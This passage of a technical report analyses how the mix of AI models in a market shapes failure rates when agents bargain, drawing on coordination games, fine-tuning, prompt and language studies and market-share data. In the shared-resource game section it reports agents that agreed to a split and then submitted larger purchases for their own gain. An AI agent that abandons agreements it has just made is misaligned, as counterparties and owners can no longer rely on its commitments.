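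The separation may be incomplete, because Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative, claimed less than OpenAI's newest models, which include the least cooperative.

The experiment has several limits:

- Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and their own copies, with only five trials for each pairing and game.
- The nine larger models played only against fixed programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move, with one trial each. The data therefore can't show how Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would bargain with each other, or with copies of themselves.
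- The models received the rules and no instructions from an owner. Affonso planned tests with different cover stories and personalities but did not run them at scale.

### Fine-tuning

A driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows that copies of one base model can be fine-tuned to follow incompatible conventions. They fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American traffic rules and another on Indian rules. Drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass under the American rules, and left under the Indian rules. Each copy then controlled a car on a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. GPT-4 Vision described the scene to the copies in words, and they chose actions such as "move to right lane". A run counted as a failure if the cars blocked the ambulance.

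Two copies without special training failed in 2 of 40 runs (5%). When an American-trained copy was paired with an Indian-trained one, they failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Anyone who grouped the cars by base model would have put them all in one group and expected few failures.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was simple, with no complex sensors or continuous steering. They also report no runs with two copies trained on the same country's rules, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning on a shared convention would have improved on the 5%. Both drivers wanted the ambulance to pass, whereas a buyer and a seller want different prices. Still, fine-tuning a negotiating agent on a firm's own past deals could change the agent's convention in the same way.

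Few firms so far train a model further after its release. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a survey for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found that 10% of AI developers did so in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those relied on outside partners. If one partner trains agents for many firms on similar data, those agents may form a single group even though they belong to different companies.

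### The owner's instructions

Written instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Zúñiga Bolívar asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some prompts described the game in plain terms, some presented it as a real-world story such as a trade negotiation, and some had the model draft a strategy, then criticise and rewrite it. The study then simulated a population of 12 players using these strategies, in which successful strategies spread by copying until one kind had taken over.

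When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive and none made random mistakes, the aggressive kind took over in 12% of runs if Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written the strategies in plain game terms, and in 59% if it had criticised and rewritten them. Across the four models, the rate for strategies in plain game terms ranged from 12% to 36%. Zúñiga Bolívar names the developer as the strongest influence overall, but in this condition changing the style of the request affected Claude's results more than switching models did.

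In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash bargain over 12 items from classified advertisements, such as bikes, cars and phones. The seller opened at the listed price, and the two sides had up to 16 turns. Eom and Khandwekar instructed some buyers to concede readily and others to be headstrong, and gave the rest no personality.

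In English, buyers who conceded readily reached a deal 98.6% of the time, headstrong buyers 34%, and buyers with no personality 25%. Across both languages, sellers who urgently needed cash made a deal 79.9% of the time, compared with 50% for other sellers. So a few sentences from their owners can make identical models behave like very different ones, and one can't reliably predict the effect from the wording. For example, headstrong buyers reached deals more often than buyers with no personality, though one would expect the opposite.

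Not all of these failures are incompatible demands in this report's sense. Each side had a private target price, and a deal was possible only if each could accept a price short of its target. The buyers without a personality often treated their target as a hard limit and walked away.

### The language of negotiation

Eom and Khandwekar ran the same negotiations in English and Korean. The agents reached a deal in 112 of 214 English negotiations (52%) and in 167 of 216 Korean ones (77%). The buyers' opening offers hardly differed between the languages, but sellers later conceded much more in Korean. Buyers who conceded readily nearly always reached a deal in both languages, so the difference in deal rates came from the other two kinds of buyer.

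Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash on both sides. The deal rate was again higher in Korean, by 13.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty range ran from 0 to 28.7. The cause is also unclear, because they translated the instructions along with the conversation, and the word for "headstrong" may be stronger in one language than in the other.

Unlike the other labels, language applies to the whole negotiation, because both agents in this experiment always used the same one. The simplest approach is to calculate a failure rate for each language and average the rates, weighting each by that language's share of negotiations. If the experiment's failure rates held in a market with 70% of its negotiations in English and 30% in Korean, about 40% of negotiations would fail.

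### Estimating the shares in a market

The best source for each model's share of negotiations is the market's own records. A marketplace or a supplier of negotiating software can count a month's negotiations by model and version, separately for buyers and sellers. The count should use the underlying model because a product's name may not identify it. 观察者网 reports, for example, that the American coding tool Cursor is built on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

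Without such records, an analyst has to fall back on public data, none of which counts negotiations. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, recommends asking of every adoption figure who was measured, what counted as adoption and when. The answers differ a great deal between the main figures for 2026:

- **Spending.** In the Menlo survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, conducted in September, Anthropic received 55% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, as 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Menlo has a stake in the result, because it is an investor in Anthropic, as 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) mentions.
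- **Customers.** Ramp, a company that handles business payments, tracks which of its customers pay for AI. In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least half of the paying businesses bought from both companies. These figures can't serve as shares, since they count the same firm more than once.
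- **Agent platforms.** In an August survey of 162 businesses described by Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, 33% named OpenAI's platform as the main one on which they build agents, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. This comes closest to counting agents, but a platform can also run models from other companies. Even if the sample were random, its size would leave an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way on OpenAI's share.

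Anthropic thus leads in spending but is well behind OpenAI and Google as a main agent platform. Most of the spending has little to do with negotiation. Kharazian finds that engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers.

#### From spending to negotiations

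Spending also misrepresents usage because prices differ. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In the Menlo survey, models with downloadable weights accounted for 19% of tokens but 4% of spending. They cost about $0.13 per million tokens, and other models cost about $0.70. Dividing each group's spending by its price gives downloadable models about 18% of tokens, close to the reported figure.

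A model's share of tokens can differ from its share of negotiations, because some models use more tokens per negotiation. If a negotiation takes 20,000 tokens on downloadable models and 40,000 on other models, which reason at greater length, downloadable models would conduct about 32% of the negotiations with 19% of the tokens and 4% of the spending.

Token shares also depend on whose usage is measured. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied OpenRouter, a service that lets users choose among hundreds of models. Downloadable models handled about a third of its tokens by late 2025, while the Menlo survey put their share among American businesses at 11% in September 2025. More than half of OpenRouter's usage comes from outside the United States.

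These shares change quickly. Two DeepSeek models handled over half of the tokens going to downloadable models on OpenRouter in late 2024. A year later no single model had more than a quarter, and new models sometimes gained substantial use within weeks. The shares therefore need to come from the same month as the measurements of the models' bargaining.

### How errors in the shares affect the result

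An error in the shares matters only if the models involved have different disagreement rates. If an analyst assigns too much of the market to one model and too little to another, the error in the population's rate is roughly:

2 × (misplaced share) × (difference between the two models' disagreement rates)

The formula has a factor of 2 because a misclassified agent can be on either side of an encounter. In the earlier population, with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, agents on the leading model had a disagreement rate of 11% and the others had a rate of 23%. If the leader's true share is 60% and one small model's is 20%, the formula gives an error of 2 × 0.1 × 12, or 2.4 percentage points. The exact error is 2.0 points because the two models' own disagreement rates also change.

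If copies of the leading model clashed 60% of the time instead of 5%, the same mistake would make the estimate too high rather than too low, at 41.6% when the true rate is 36.4%.

The next table applies the earlier assumption, that copies clash 5% of the time and mixed pairs 25%, to the public data. Each company counts as one group, except that downloadable models are separate groups, and everything unlisted counts as many tiny groups. The token row is an estimate from the Menlo figures, assuming all other models have the same price.

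| Basis for the shares | Concentration index | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.41 | 16.9% |
| Tokens | 0.30 | 18.9% |
| Main agent platform | 0.18 | 21.5% |

The choice of data changes the result by less than 5 percentage points, even though the index in the top row is more than twice that in the bottom row. An error in the pairwise rates can change the result by a similar amount. If copies actually clash 15% of the time, the rate in the top row rises from 16.9% to 20.9%.

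Company shares also combine different versions of each company's models. In Ramp's October data, the most advanced model lines accounted for 69.5% of spending and cheaper or older models for the rest. If Anthropic's 55% in the first row were split 70 to 30 between larger and smaller models that bargain differently, the index would fall from 0.41 to 0.28 and the disagreement rate would rise to 19.4%. Splitting the other companies' models by version would lower the index further, while merging models from different companies that bargain alike would raise it. The public data contain no information about how the models bargain, so they can't establish how many groups there are.

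## Testing whether agents share a convention

An analyst can't tell from market data which models bargain alike, but can learn a good deal about it without running negotiations. The analyst asks each agent the same question many times, in separate sessions, and counts how often the answers match.

### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the probability that two agents who answer independently give the same answer. For model X and model Y it is:

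agreement rate = Σ (share of X's answers that are r) × (share of Y's answers that are r)

The sum covers every possible answer r. Suppose an analyst asks each model ten times to name a city. X names Paris seven times and Tokyo three times, while Y names Paris four times and London six times. They can match only on Paris, so their agreement rate is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%.

For two copies of X, the analyst has to draw two of the same ten answers without replacement, because an answer always matches itself. The match rate is (7/10 × 6/9) + (3/10 × 2/9), or 53%. This is the concentration index applied to answers instead of models, with the same correction as in a small market.

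### How often copies of a model match

Ballestero and colleagues used this measure in their naming experiment to separate two reasons why agents give the same answer. Primary monoculture is how similar agents are when they have no reason to be similar. Strategic monoculture is how much that similarity changes when they gain from matching or differing.

In November 2025, the team put 12 open questions to 16 models, such as naming a city, a colour, a month or a positive number. One version of each question asked only for a valid answer. A second promised a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third promised a reward for giving a different one. The team collected 50 answers per model to each version of each question, for a total of 28,800. They also recruited 301 people in the United States, gave each person one version of all 12 questions, and offered a $1 bonus. The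 table shows the average agreement rates.

| | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Most of the copies' advantage over people in matching is primary monoculture, because they already agreed 58% of the time with nothing at stake. Rewarding matching raised agreement by 14 percentage points, and rewarding differing lowered it by 31. The shares of some individual answers changed much more. The number 1 rose from 5.8% of the models' answers when any number would do to 78.8% when matching was rewarded.

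Pairs of models that gave similar answers without a reward also tended to match more often in the other two versions. An unprompted test therefore gives some evidence of how agents will behave when they need to coordinate.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave matching answers 92 or 93% of the time in all three versions, including the one that rewarded it for differing. DeepSeek-R1 matched 75% of the time when rewarded for matching and only 11% when rewarded for differing. Models that reason step by step before answering were generally better than the others at differing and about as good at matching.

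People and models also tend to choose different answers. Ballestero and colleagues ran the human experiment on 24 November, and 36% of the people who were rewarded for matching chose November, probably because of the date. The models chose January most often (51%). A convention that works well among copies of a model may therefore fail when the partner is a person.

#### What changes the agreement rate

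Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. The lowest setting raised agreement in all three versions. The highest setting lowered it by a statistically insignificant amount, and people were still better at differing. Lowering the temperature to make copies match more often also makes it harder for them to differ.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect. The match rate rose by 1.7 percentage points when models were rewarded for matching and fell by 2 points when they were rewarded for differing, and neither change was significant. But models without step-by-step reasoning became significantly better at differing when told that their partner was a copy. Telling models that the partner was a person made no significant difference.

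Copies matched 12% of the time when each model had to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, compared with 27% when the models were merely trying to differ. So the models had enough answers available but did not spread their choices over them when merely trying to differ.

### From matching answers to compatible claims

When agents divide a sum, their claims need to be compatible rather than identical, so matching helps only when each agent knows its role. The agents can then match on the seller's share. If both think it should be 55 out of 100, the seller's agent claims 55 and the buyer's agent claims 45.

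Suppose every agent has such a view of the seller's share and acts on it in either role. If the two views are the same, the claims add up to exactly 100. If they differ, the seller's agent asks for more than the buyer's agent leaves in half of the cases, averaged over both role orders, and for less in the other half. Only the first case is a clash, so:

disagreement rate = (1 − agreement rate) ÷ 2

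If agents matched on the seller's share as often as they matched on cities and colours, copies of the same model would clash 14% of the time, different models about 24%, and people about 35%. In the population split 70, 10, 10 and 10% among four models, agents would clash 18.6% of the time. These figures only illustrate the formula, because choosing a share is different from naming a city. Agents gain from a larger share and may favour the side they represent.

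For example, suppose a model claims 55 as seller 60% of the time and 50 otherwise. As buyer, it claims 50 half the time and 45 the other half. Two copies make claims that total exactly 100 in 50% of encounters, so the formula predicts a clash in 25%. The actual clash rate is 30%, because the seller claims 55 and the buyer 50 in 0.6 × 0.5 of encounters. In the remaining 20%, 5 goes unclaimed. A test for bargaining agents should therefore count totals above 100 directly and use the agreement rate only as a supplement.

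#### When the roles are the same

Copies of one model have a harder problem when nothing distinguishes the two sides and both want the same part. Suppose the agents of two delivery firms each choose a loading time at the same dock, and neither firm gets a slot if they choose the same time. If the agents chose different times as often as participants made different choices in the experiment, copies would collide 27% of the time, different models 9% and people 4%.

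Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, 2026) tested for the same weakness in a set of simple games. They told each of 13 models only that the other player was running the same model, then had the two copies each choose once without communicating. One of the games was chicken, in which each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. A demand game in which each side can claim only 45 or 55 has the same structure.

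The team scored each result from −1, the worst joint outcome, to 1, the best. A score of zero matched the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Most of the 11 smaller models with downloadable weights scored near zero in chicken, and several scored below −0.5 in a game that simply rewarded players for choosing differently. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did far better in both games. Leading models may therefore find it easier to choose differently from each other, although the experiment can't separate a model's ability from how its provider runs it.

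#### A division game with visible roles

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested a division game in which the players' positions give them roles. In the Bargaining Table, two players stand on different squares of a 9 × 9 board with several disks worth points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. An obvious convention is to give each disk to the nearer player.

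The experiment combined the choices of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B with choices that university students had made in an earlier study. The next table gives the joint scores, summed over the game's ten boards. Where there are two figures, there is one for each side the model or program played. The last column is calculated from these totals and the 104 points that the disks on all ten boards are worth together.

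| Players | Joint score | Share of value in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 51.5 | 36% |
| A student and GPT-oss-120B | 60.8 or 61.3 | 30% or 29% |
| A student and a program that gives each disk to the nearer player | 65.6 or 75.7 | 26% or 19% |
| A student and a program that claims every disk | 26.4 or 29.6 | 53% or 51% |

GPT-oss-120B disagreed with students less often than students disagreed with one another. By the same calculation, students and the smaller GPT-oss-20B disputed about 39% of the value, so two models that OpenAI released together bargained differently. The disputes include disks that each player assigned to the other, which are a failure to coordinate but not incompatible demands. These results come from pairing a model with a student, so they don't show how two copies of the same model would divide the board.

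Aharon and colleagues also gave models and people multiple-choice questions. In one, two players had to pick the same prize out of five. Two randomly drawn people matched 87% of the time, mostly on money. The models matched 54% of the time and most often chose chocolate. Across the questions, models from the same family matched more often than models from different families.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the experimenters had shuffled the order. Two agents with identical prompts might therefore appear to share a convention only because both choose the first option, and the agreement would disappear if their owners listed the options in different orders.

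### When people write the instructions

In the experiments above, every copy received nearly the same prompt, but firms write their own. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) provides evidence on how this affects negotiations. Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000.

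Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could test them as often as they liked. Their bonus depended on the average surplus their agents won. Other participants negotiated over the same car themselves, in real time.

The outcomes varied at least as much when agents bargained as when people did. The people who wrote the agents' instructions all had the same goal, but the text of their instructions explained about 63% of the variation in the agents' results. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. Better models made little difference.

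This seems to conflict with the high agreement rates that Ballestero and colleagues found. They tested a form of customisation by telling models to answer as 50 different people, described by age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. The models' answers became somewhat more like people's, but the main results stayed the same. One likely reason for the difference is that the descriptions of people didn't include bargaining instructions, while the agents in the car negotiation were given strategies. An owner's strategy may therefore override a convention that copies would otherwise share.

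However, varied outcomes don't imply frequent disagreement. One pair of agents could settle on $19,000 and another pair on $21,000. Outcomes in the car experiment clustered at an equal split and at zero, which was also the score for a failed negotiation, so the spread of outcomes alone doesn't show how many negotiations failed.

### Choosing a baseline

An agreement rate of 58% is high compared with 14% for people, but it might look ordinary in another comparison. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that every estimate of monoculture depends on the analyst's choice of baseline, meaning how often independent agents would be expected to agree, and on which models and questions the analyst includes.

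Researchers often look for shared errors in exam answers, but two models with no link between them can agree more often than expected because some questions are easier than others. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their results are independent, both should be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. But suppose both models always get half of the questions right, and each independently has a 60% chance on the rest. They then agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall, which is 8 percentage points more than expected.

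Jo and colleagues reanalysed two collections of test results, one covering 72 models and the other 451. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any level of agreement.

The results also depended on which models the team compared. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when the team analysed them alone, because a question they all got right looked easy. Their similarity became visible once the team included models from other companies. The more alike a group of models is, the harder it is to detect their similarity by comparing them only with each other.

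#### A baseline for claims in a division

In bargaining, the counterpart of an easy question is a situation with an obvious split. Suppose an equal split is obvious in half of a market's negotiations, and a 60–40 split in the seller's favour is obvious in the other half. If all models recognise the obvious split, no pair clashes. An analyst who builds the baseline by pairing sellers' and buyers' claims from different negotiations would find that 25% of these artificial pairs clash, because a seller's claim of 60 would sometimes meet a buyer's claim of 50. It would then look as if sharing a model prevents clashes in 25% of encounters, even though agents using different models would not clash either.

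A better baseline is how often the same agents would clash with partners on other models in the same situation. This comparison addresses the effect of the model mix, meaning what would change if an agent's partner ran on a different model. It also avoids having to define what independent bargaining would look like. A human baseline would instead test whether replacing human negotiators with AI agents changes the disagreement rate.

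The result still depends on which models the analyst tests. Suppose three models claim 55 as seller and 45 as buyer, and a fourth claims 45 as seller and 55 as buyer. An analyst who tests only the first three finds that mixed pairs never clash. Adding the fourth and counting every pair equally raises the clash rate among mixed pairs to 25%. If the fourth model runs only 1% of the agents and the others run 33% each, about 1.5% of mixed encounters end in a clash. The analyst should therefore include every model with a substantial share of the market and weight each pair by how often it meets.

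### A short test protocol

1. Write scenarios that resemble real negotiations in the market. Include some with one obvious split, some with two plausible splits, and some in which one side has a better alternative to a deal.
2. Set up the agents as their owners use them, with the same instructions, temperature and language.
3. Ask each agent for a single final claim, as buyer and as seller, in a new session each time. Explain the rules of the demand game in the prompt. Shuffle the order in which the prompt mentions the roles and any possible splits.
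4. Within each scenario, combine every seller's claim with every buyer's claim and count the totals above 100. Because the agents answer independently, this gives a clash rate for every pair of models without further queries. With 50 answers per role, a clash rate of 30% has an uncertainty of about 11 percentage points either way, and with 500 answers about 3.
5. Calculate each model's overclaim and its gap between the two roles, to separate shared greed from a shared convention.
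6. Compare same-model pairs with mixed pairs in the same scenario, weighted by market share. Then leave out one model at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, report the range of results and look for the model or scenario responsible.

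## Measuring disagreement in same-model and mixed pairs

Single claims show which agents would clash if neither could reply. Agents that exchange offers can settle such a clash, or fail to agree for reasons that a single claim doesn't reveal. The next step is to let them bargain and count the cases where they fail to reach a possible deal.

### Designing the test

The population formula requires a disagreement rate for every pair of models. Three models form six pairs, three same-model and three mixed. If the agents act as buyer and seller, each mixed pair can take the roles in two ways, for a total of nine combinations. Either side can also speak first, which doubles the total to 18 set-ups. With 13 models, there are 338 set-ups.

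Testing a mixed pair in only one role order can give the wrong disagreement rate. In the earlier example, models X and Y clashed only when X sold to Y, so an analyst who always made Y the seller would record a rate of 0% instead of 50%.

Role and speaking order also affect how negotiations turn out. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate scenarios adapted from business-school courses, and estimated both effects separately from each model's skill. In one scenario, a homeowner and a contractor negotiated a single price. Their roles alone would have led two equally skilled models to split the surplus about 62 to 38. If the roles had also been equal, the agent that spoke first would have received about 46% of the surplus.

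All pairs should face the same scenarios, and each main scenario should allow a deal. A few extra scenarios with no acceptable deal are a useful check, since an agent may have a low disagreement rate only because it accepts terms its owner has ruled out. Zhu and colleagues gave 232 models a negotiation in which the buyer insisted on using a site freely and the seller would sell only if its current use continued. Copies of each model played both sides six times, and 83 models reached a deal at least once.

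The number of runs depends on the difference the analyst wants to detect. Each pair needs about 200 independent negotiations for an 80% chance of telling a disagreement rate of 10% from one of 20%, and more than 750 for the same chance of telling 1% from 3%.

### A game in which excess claims cancel the round

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested same-model and mixed pairs in the same scenarios. Two agents buy from a common stock, for example 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each has a budget and a private list of three projects that turn resources into points. The agents can each send up to five messages, then submit their purchases without seeing the other's. If their combined purchases exceed the stock of any resource, the game cancels the round and both score zero. The messages aren't binding, so the last step works like a demand game.

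In one scenario, the first agent's best project turns 5 wood and 1 stone into 9 points, and the second agent's turns 1 wood and 5 stone into 9 points. On its own, each agent would run its project twice and score 18. If both did so, they would need 12 wood and 12 stone, and the round would fail. If each runs its project once, each gets 9 points.

The best joint score in this scenario is 19, and the two individual best scores add up to 36. The ratio of these numbers, here 0.53, measures how strongly the agents' goals conflict. The experiment tests ratios of about 0.5 (strong conflict), 0.8 (moderate conflict) and 1 (no conflict). Even at a ratio of 1, the agents can choose incompatible plans, because each may have several equally good ones and only some of them fit together.

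The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each of the six pairs played 120 four-round games, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds, and the experimenters swapped which agent spoke first. In half of the games, one agent had no memory of earlier rounds. In half, the projects changed every round. The experiment used only scenarios that every model had solved alone when it could see both sides' projects, so the problems themselves were not too hard.

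The table shows the disagreement rate, the share of rounds that excess claims cancelled.

| Pair | Strong conflict | Moderate conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 Mini | 22.7% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Two copies of Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| Two copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash | 38.8% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini | 10.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
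| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 16.9% | 7.5% |

Under strong conflict, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini clashed less than half as often with each other as with their own copies. GPT-5 Mini also clashed less often with Qwen than with its own copy, while Sonnet 4.5 clashed about as often with either.

The advantage of mixed pairs shrinks as the goals become more compatible. At the two lower levels of conflict, both mixed pairs that include Qwen clashed more often than two copies of the better model in the pair. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict, and that individual ability matters more when they don't. At every level, though, every mixed pair clashed less often than the average of its two models' same-model pairs.

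Mixed pairs were no better at finding the best plan. Under strong conflict, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached the best joint score in 34.4% of rounds, compared with 38.4% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The mixed pair still earned more overall, with 79.8% of the best possible joint score against 68.2%, because it lost fewer rounds entirely.

#### The disagreement rate of a mixed population

If half of the agents run on Sonnet 4.5 and half on GPT-5 Mini, a quarter of encounters are between copies of each model and half are mixed. Under strong conflict the disagreement rate is:

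0.25 × 30.0 + 0.25 × 22.7 + 0.5 × 10.6 = 18.5%

The next table gives the same calculation for other populations.

| Population | Strong conflict | Moderate conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPT-5 Mini | 22.7% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| All Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| All Qwen 3.5 Flash | 38.8% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| Half Sonnet 4.5, half GPT-5 Mini | 18.5% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| One third each | 22.8% | 14.2% | 6.3% |

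The half-and-half mix does better than either model alone at every level of conflict. The exact proportions matter little. Under strong conflict, the best mix is 62% GPT-5 Mini and has a rate of 18.1%. Adding Qwen as an equal third raises the rate to 22.8%, which is no better than using GPT-5 Mini everywhere. When conflict is moderate or absent, the three-way mix is clearly worse than GPT-5 Mini alone.

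Under strong conflict, copies of the same model clash 30.5% of the time on average and mixed pairs 19.0%, so concentration on one model usually raises the rate. Most of the earlier illustrations assumed the opposite. Firms would also have a reason to diversify. If every firm ran GPT-5 Mini, a single firm that switched to Sonnet 4.5 would cut its own disagreement rate from 22.7% to 10.6%.

#### Why the copies clashed more often

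A difference in how much each model claims can't by itself explain why Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini disagreed less often with each other than either did with a copy of itself. If that were the only difference between the models, the mixed pair's total claim would fall between the totals of the two same-model pairs, and its disagreement rate should too.

One possible explanation is that copies of a model find it hard to choose differently, as they did in the naming experiment and the game of chicken. Another is that the two models have complementary habits. Across all its partners, Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of explicit proposals and usually talked until it ran out of messages. GPT-5 Mini accepted 21% and often submitted its purchase early. An agent that sticks to its plan may coordinate more easily with one that accepts proposals than with one that also sticks to its plan. The experiment didn't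 test either explanation.

#### Failures that are not about fairness

Many rounds failed after the agents had apparently agreed. Yao and colleagues had a language model label what happened in each round, and in 41.7% of the cancelled rounds it found that an agent had abandoned an agreement. Some agents proposed a split and then worked out their purchase without referring to it. Others dropped the agreement when they noticed a purchase that would earn them more. The labels matched those of human annotators only moderately well in a sample of 40 rounds, so the percentage is approximate.

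Conversation still prevented most clashes. In a separate run without messages, copies of the same model clashed in 78% of rounds under strong conflict and 39% with no conflict. With messages, copies clashed in about 31% and 9%.

When the experimenters showed GPT-5 Mini and Qwen each other's projects before they talked, the pair's average disagreement rate over the three levels fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. The share of rounds in which an agent abandoned an agreement hardly changed (from 14.8% to 13.8%). This suggests using software to check an agent's final claim against the split it has just accepted, which would not require changing the mix of models.

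Equal splits caused a different kind of loss. They are easy to agree on but waste value when the two agents need different things. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best joint score.

### When agents can keep making offers

The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found almost no failed deals, even though the buyer's share ranged from 38% to 91% when both agents used the same model. Each of the three mixed pairs of leading models reached a deal in all 480 of its negotiations, 240 with each model as the buyer. The three leading models also always reached a deal with copies of themselves, so mixing them made no difference to the disagreement rate.

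The conflicting conventions affected the price instead. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus in mixed pairs. The last column gives the average of the buyer's shares in the two models' same-model pairs.

| Pair | First model sells | Second model sells | Average of both orders | Average of same-model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 59% | 66% | 63% | 65% |
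| Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | 61% | 79% | 70% | 73% |

The last two columns differ by at most 3 percentage points. We would expect this if the price always settled at the same fraction of the way between what the seller wanted and what the buyer wanted, because the two role orders together contain the same four positions as the two same-model pairs, as in the demand game. The agents seem to have compromised when their conventions were incompatible.

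A compromise can still favor one side. Gemini-3-Pro got 54% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2 and 57% when it sold to it. Qwen3-Max kept only 34% when it sold to GPT-5.2 and 21% when it sold to Gemini-3-Pro. Qwen3-Max buyers do very well against Qwen3-Max sellers because those sellers concede easily, and other models can exploit this too.

#### How a clash becomes a delay

Suppose a seller opens by claiming 62 of a surplus of 100 and a buyer by claiming 91, so their claims exceed the surplus by 53. If each side lowers its claim by 10 per round, the claims fit after three rounds. If the deal loses 10% of its remaining value each round, the two sides lose about 27% of the surplus to delay.

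If the buyer refuses to move and the seller gives up 20 per round, the deal takes just as long, but the seller ends up with only 9. If both sides give up just 2 per round, ten rounds reduce the excess by 40, and the negotiation fails when time runs out. In general, a deal fails when:

initial excess > number of rounds × combined concession per round

The disagreement rate therefore depends on the deadline and on how fast agents concede, as well as on their conventions. The agents in the supply-chain study had ten rounds and usually conceded quickly enough to agree in time. When the instructions no longer mentioned a cost of delay, the average same-model negotiation lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds. When the agents could send only numbers, same-model pairs failed to agree 3.6% of the time instead of 1.1%.

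The two experiments also differ in whether agreements were binding. In the supply-chain study, an offer became a contract as soon as the other side accepted it, but in the shared-resource game, agents could agree on a split and then submit something else. A market that makes acceptance binding prevents that kind of failure.

Mixing models did make results slightly worse in the supply-chain study, although it often improved them in the shared-resource game. The supply-chain contracts specified a quantity as well as a payment, and a poorly chosen quantity wastes part of the surplus. Excluding losses from delay, the three leading models lost an average of 1.1% of the possible surplus when paired with copies of themselves and 3.2% when paired with one another. A population with equal shares of the three would lose about 2.5%.

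### Evidence from other negotiations

Failure rates in Zhu and colleagues' experiment fall between these two. Negotiators had up to six rounds to agree, and each knew only its own preferences and alternative to a deal. Each model negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself 20 times. Mixed pairs negotiated three other scenarios: another job offer, a licence for an invention and the contractor's price. Each mixed pair negotiated each scenario six times in each role order.

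The next table shows how often negotiations ended without a deal. The mixed-pair figures are averages calculated from the published deal rates of the 13 models. In the second row, extra software tracked the offers and planned each agent's next move.

| | Same-model pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models on their own | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Models with planning software | 14.6% | 8.8% |

The first row shows practically no difference, and mixed pairs did better in the second. But same-model and mixed pairs never negotiated the same scenario, so a difference between the scenarios could hide an effect of the model mix or make one appear where there is none.

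Differences between models were larger. In mixed pairs without the extra software, 3.5% of negotiations involving xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed, compared with 21.1% of those involving Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in all 20 negotiations with a copy of itself but failed in 15.7% of those with other models. The average failure rate for all mixed pairs would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in any particular market.

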